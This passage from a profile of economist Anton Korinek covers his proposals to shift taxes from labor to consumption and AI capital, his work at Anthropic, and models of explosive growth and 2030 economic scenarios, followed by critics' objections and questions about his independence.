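Korinek has also become more specific about the value of work. In 2017 he and Stiglitz had favored subsidizing jobs if work gives people meaning. In the interview with Sablik he imagined robots that do everything for a penny a day. People who find their work meaningful would keep working for that wage, much as many retirees volunteer. A government would have a reason to encourage work only if people underestimated how much work benefits them, or if their work also benefited others, for example by giving coworkers companionship.

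### From taxing work to taxing machines

Korinek developed the tax side of his plan with Lee Lockwood, an economist at the University of Virginia. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026). If labor's share of national income fell to 10%, even a 100% tax on wages could raise no more than 10% of national income. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore recommend shifting taxes from labor to consumption, and eventually to the capital behind AI systems.

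They prefer to tax consumption before capital because a steady consumption tax doesn't discourage investment. Suppose the tax takes 20 cents of every dollar people spend. Someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today. If she invests the money and it doubles, she can buy $160 worth, so waiting still doubles what she can buy. If the government takes 20% of her investment income instead, her $100 grows to only $180, and she has less reason to invest. A consumption tax also reaches people who earn no wages and live off their wealth, because they pay the tax when they spend.

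Critics object that consumption taxes hit the poor hardest, because the poor spend a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood would pay the revenue out to everyone equally. With a 20% tax, someone who spends $20,000 pays $4,000 and someone who spends $200,000 pays $40,000. If they split the revenue equally, each gets $22,000, leaving the first person $18,000 better off and the second $18,000 worse off.

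By the same reasoning, Korinek and Lockwood argue that a government could tax chatbots or robot deliveries when consumers buy them, but should not yet tax the computers and robots that businesses use. They compare taxing those machines to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. *Position* (2026) builds on their analysis to propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process.

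Governments now have good reason to tax nearly all goods at the same rate. Anthony Atkinson and Stiglitz showed in 1976 that, under fairly broad conditions, a government can redistribute more efficiently by taxing earnings than by taxing luxuries. As earnings shrink, this argument weakens, and it may make sense to put higher taxes on whatever is hardest to hide. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, meaning profits beyond those needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as income from land or a unique dataset.

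The move to taxing AI capital is much more speculative. Korinek and Lockwood imagine AI systems that run companies by themselves and put nearly everything they earn into more data centers and power plants. People would earn little and consume only a small part of what the economy produced, so taxes on wages and consumption would raise too little. A government would have to decide how much of the AI systems' capital to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. On $100 trillion of AI capital, that would raise $4 trillion in the first year. The calculation assumes that a government could still collect the tax from such systems.

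Other economists disagree about the timing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) supports consumption taxes during the transition and agrees that they may fail later. But *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes optimal once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon. Korinek and Lockwood study taxes as a way to raise and redistribute money, and explicitly leave out their use for steering technology. Yet Korinek's work with Stiglitz recommends taxing technologies according to how they affect workers, and a robot tax is a crude way to do that. He has not yet worked out how a single tax should balance these two aims.

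For now, Korinek and Lockwood suggest public funds that invest in AI companies. If AI transforms the economy, the funds' returns rise, and if progress stalls, the government has not committed to a tax it does not need.

### Organizing a field

Korinek told Sablik that until very recently "almost nobody" in economics took transformative AI seriously. He has helped change this partly by building institutions. He leads the research and policy network on AI at the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists. In August 2025 he launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at Virginia and became its faculty director.

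In 2025 he also worked with two economists known for their research on digital technology, Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson, to write *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. The paper lists nine "Grand Challenges". Some, including income distribution and relations between countries, overlap with Korinek's own eight. Others, such as human well-being and the flow of information, go beyond the usual scope of economic policy.

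In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the leading network of research economists in the United States, held a workshop on the subject. Chad Jones of Stanford presented a rough calculation suggesting that society should spend more than 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk that AI causes a global catastrophe. Korinek and Lockwood presented their tax paper. Their discussant, Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School, wrote in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) that transformative AI might soon force changes in public finance as large as the creation of the welfare state.

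The University of Chicago Press then published *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2026), which includes Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* as chapter 15. Korinek credits the NBER with making the subject respectable, and he advises colleagues to study how AGI would affect whatever they already work on.

He also became better known outside economics. He co-edited the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), and *TIME* magazine put him on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

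AI companies were also interested. Korinek and Suh had presented their scenarios at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before publishing them. On 28 April 2025 Anthropic announced an Economic Advisory Council to advise it on how AI affects jobs, growth and society, and to suggest new directions for its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications* names the eight founding members, including Korinek and Tyler Cowen of George Mason University. In June, Hendrick (2025) put the number at ten in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*. Verdict reported that Anthropic planned to add more members, so the council had probably grown by two.

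Korinek described his role as guiding research and commenting on Anthropic's assessments of its economic impact, so that they "capture the full picture". He took no pay, to stay independent as a researcher. When he and Lockwood published their tax proposals in January 2026, they disclosed his seat on the council and stated that Anthropic had no input into the analysis. Two months later he took leave from Virginia to join the company's economics research team, as Waters (2026) reported in *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*.

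## Research at Anthropic and its reception, since March 2026

Anthropic announced Korinek as a founding hire of the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company under co-founder Jack Clark. As Head of Transformative AI Economic Studies, he leads work there on "how transformative AI could reshape the very nature of economic activity". When Cole profiled him on 14 September 2026, he still held that post and was still co-director of EconTAI at Virginia, which runs workshops where faculty and students from every field plan for different AI futures.

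In May 2026 Korinek and three co-authors published a theory of how AI that does AI research could make growth explode. In September he and the institute's economists published a model of the US economy up to 2030 in which growth cannot explode. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about bottlenecks and feedback.

### When AI does the research

Korinek wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) with Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought and two PhD candidates, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The paper examines when AI that does research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, a question he had also raised in his survey with Trammell.

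A made-up example with software alone shows how much of the research AI must do for growth to explode. Suppose 10% more research effort eventually makes AI software 15% better, and AI does half of the research. Software that is 10% better gives a lab 10% more AI researchers for the same computing bill. People still do the other half of the work, so total effort rises by only about 5%. That improves software by another 7.5%, then 5.6%, and the shrinking gains add up to 40%. If AI does 80% of the research, the first 10% leads to 12%, then 14.4%, and growth explodes. The threshold is two thirds, where each gain leads to another of the same size, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

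Better chips also give a lab more AI researchers, and AI can help design chips. Korinek's survey with Trammell put the eventual gain in chips from 10% more research effort at about 50%. If AI did just 18% of the research in both fields, 10% more AI researchers would mean 1.8% more effort, which would improve software by 2.7% and chips by 9%. Together, these gains would give the lab nearly 12% more AI researchers, enough for an explosion that neither field could have started alone. Economic growth adds another feedback loop, since a richer economy can pay for more chips and research.

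In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the threshold at 13% of tasks when all the loops are running and AI automates the same share of every sector. About 8% would be enough to double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward the threshold as automating one in ordinary production.

In the paper's simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite (a "singularity") within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the date is best read as the point by which some limit outside the model must have taken hold.

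Korinek gave Cole a shorter time, "within as little as three years", if "we fully automate AI research". Both figures count from the automation of research, not from today. But three years is the fast end of a range, and "AI research" may include chips, which matter enough in the model that fully automating them would bring the date forward. The six-year figure is safer to cite because its assumptions are stated, while Cole doesn't give those behind the three-year figure.

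Even so, the simulation makes the generous assumption that ever more AI work can make up for a fixed amount of human work. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that the tasks only people can do would hold back everything else, so each additional AI worker would add less than the last. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They describe their result as a statement about possibility and concede that an economy only just past the threshold might need decades to reach explosive growth.

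### Three versions of 2030

Jones also co-wrote the September model, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Its inputs are how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how much of that work people actually use it for, how much more productive it makes them, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people.

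In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's work and people use it for 40% of that, so they use it for 12% of all work. Multiplying that share by a gain of 0.45 in logarithms (about 57%) and by labor's 60% share of costs gives a rise in productivity of about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, mostly because investors respond by building 14% more capital.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey median |
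|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
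| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Cognitive unemployment (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |

Cognitive workers are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up 62% of US employment. The model assumes that AI affects only their work.

How buyers respond when AI makes some work cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.5. If the price of reviewing a contract falls by 10% relative to other work, people buy only about 5% more reviews. They then spend less on reviews and more on work that AI can't do. This raises the pay of electricians and nursing aides, but it also makes their work a bottleneck on growth. There are fewer jobs for reviewers, because if AI lets each of them do 10% more, firms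 need about 5% fewer. The six-year simulation in the May paper uses an elasticity of 1, so bottlenecks never tighten there. The evidence for 0.5 is thin. The figure goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates are above 1.

People who lose cognitive jobs mostly have to find work of another kind. In normal times, searching in the other group of occupations is 17% as effective as searching in one's own. This falls to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, on the reasoning that a software engineer can't become an electrician overnight, especially when many others are trying.

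Unemployment also depends on how fast wages fall. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year cognitive wages close half the gap to the level at which no additional workers would be out of a job, though they acknowledge that economists don't agree on the speed. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly moved, unemployment would reach 24%. The estimate of nearly one in five therefore falls within a wide range, and cognitive workers would lose heavily at both ends, through lower pay or lost jobs.

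In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole get almost exactly what they would have had without AI, because they receive 45% of an economy that is about a third larger. Tabarrok (2026) welcomed this in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* as the central point of his own work. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up for what cognitive workers lose.

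Tabarrok's point holds only if investors build capital quickly. When Korinek and his colleagues made the supply of capital a third as responsive, the average wage in the extreme scenario was 9.2% below its no-AI level instead of 9.7% above it. In a variant where AI replaces many workers but saves only a moderate amount on each task, compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain in GDP. Korinek and his colleagues say their main assumption about capital is more optimistic than five years of saving at historical rates would justify, but argue that computing capacity takes only a year or two to build.

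### What Americans expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults for their views on AI's abilities, use and effects. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional by 2030. Opinions differed widely. While 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, 40% said it never would. About 30% thought AI would save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time.

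When Korinek and colleagues put these answers into the model, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario. This is weaker support for the scenario than it looks. The results come only from the 3,259 people who answered every question. The survey also didn't ask about new tasks, the stickiness of wages or the supply of capital, so the researchers used the substantial scenario's own values for those. And the results show only what would follow from the beliefs of the public, who have no special knowledge of 2030.

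### Why this economy cannot explode

In the September model, research gets the same share of GDP with AI as without it, so even in the extreme scenario the research budget is only about a third larger. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but this takes decades, and the increase by 2030 is 0.6%. The model also fixes the path of AI's progress in advance, so new ideas never improve AI itself. This leaves out the feedback loop that drives the May paper, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound.

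The model can still include self-improving AI as an assumption, but it does not predict whether such AI is coming. Anthropic's public version, *What will our economic future look like?*, says the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI.

Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Robots would threaten the jobs that displaced office workers move into. Other omissions include catastrophic risks, politics and disruption in financial markets. The model also leaves out the possibility that laid-off workers cut their spending, causing other people to lose their jobs. Korinek spent fifteen years studying such spirals, and without them the model probably understates how bad a fast transition could get.

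### Back to interest rates

In June, he came closer to his old subject in a keynote at the Bank of England. His slides (Korinek, 2026, in *Transformative AI*) cover the natural rate of interest, the rate that keeps an economy neither overheated nor slack. AI raises this rate because companies compete for savings to build data centers, but it also lowers the rate because workers who fear for their jobs save more. The strength of the second effect depends on household finances.

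If layoffs in particular occupations depress demand, a central bank can do little about it, because one interest rate applies to everybody. Korinek recommended using fiscal policy to send money to the people affected, so that the central bank can focus on the economy as a whole. The argument resembles his case for taxing risky and safe capital flows at different rates.

Korinek expects the natural rate of interest under AGI to equal a machine's annual output as a share of its value, minus the share lost to wear. Korinek and Suh assumed 50% for output and 10% for wear, which would make the rate 40% a year. The underlying notes on monetary policy, by Korinek and Mikael Juselius, were still unfinished.

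The keynote also drew on *Measuring the AI Economy*, a paper he wrote with Patrick McKelvey in May. They treat AI as a separate economy that imports chips and energy from the human one, so they can track its output before it shows up in national statistics. Korinek told Cole that by some measures AI production has been growing by more than 2,000% a year, though in the big macroeconomic numbers "you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

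### Who has taken up the work

Korinek has presented his views to central banks in the Bank of England keynote and an interview with the Richmond Fed. Central Banking, a trade publication, covered his survey with Trammell in *AI could trigger explosive growth*. This attention falls short of the use that the IMF's evaluators made of his research in 2020.

His influence is easier to see inside Anthropic, but it is hard to separate from that of his colleagues. Anthropic plans to use the scenario model to help decide which research on job losses to fund and which policies to propose. In September its chief economist, Peter McCrory, told a Harvard audience that his team wants to find out whether the company can steer its technology towards helping workers. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he added, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring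 Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Korinek had urged developers to try this since 2021, but other economists had worked on the idea too.

In a Chinese report on the same event, Zhao Ying (2026) writes that McCrory, like Korinek and Lockwood, suggested taxing consumption if the labor share falls. McCrory also compared a tax on tokens to a tax on tobacco, meaning that it would discourage excessive use, a purpose Korinek and Lockwood had set aside.

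In October Clark spoke at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) reported that an internal model was "projecting" US output of close to $44 trillion by 2030. That figure comes from the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, who state that their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probability to any of them.

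Korinek and his co-authors on the May paper were among the first to sign *We Must Act Now*, a statement of 13 July 2026 calling on economists and policymakers to study transformative AI and build institutions to steer it. More than 200 economists and technology leaders signed, including over a dozen Nobel laureates.

### Critics, and the question of independence

Before publishing the scenarios, the team showed a draft to outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and David Romer. Several objected that AI may raise the returns to capital and that wages in exposed occupations may diverge from wages elsewhere, and the team changed the model. Other objections remain. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations will shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show. More than one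 thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. At the Harvard event, the economist Jason Furman argued the opposite, that unautomated work may limit growth.

In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reported that AI companies were hiring professors to produce research for decision-makers in government and business, and that some observers fear corporate backing can distort such work. Korinek had kept his distance from Anthropic by serving unpaid on its advisory council, but he lost that distance when he became an employee.

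He has dealt with this mainly through disclaimers. The Bank of England slides state that the views are his own and rest on research at Virginia, and a note on the column about explosive growth says that its research was also done there. This is a fair defense of work he did before he joined, but a weaker one for the scenarios, which are an Anthropic Institute working paper. McCrory is a co-author, Clark "provided direction throughout" the wider project, and the authors used Anthropic's model Claude as a research and writing assistant. They also state that the views are theirs and not necessarily the company's.

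The results are not obviously flattering to an AI company, since nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are out of a job in one scenario. Publishing the reviewers' open objections also counts in the authors' favor. But the first finding on the public page, that AI grows the economy in every scenario, follows almost directly from the set-up, because the authors assume that AI makes work cheaper and leave out the financial crises and slumps in demand that could make GDP fall.

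Outsiders can check part of this. Anyone can change the main inputs in the online version, and the Census Bureau surveys how many firms use AI. But the starting estimate of how much work AI already affects comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude.
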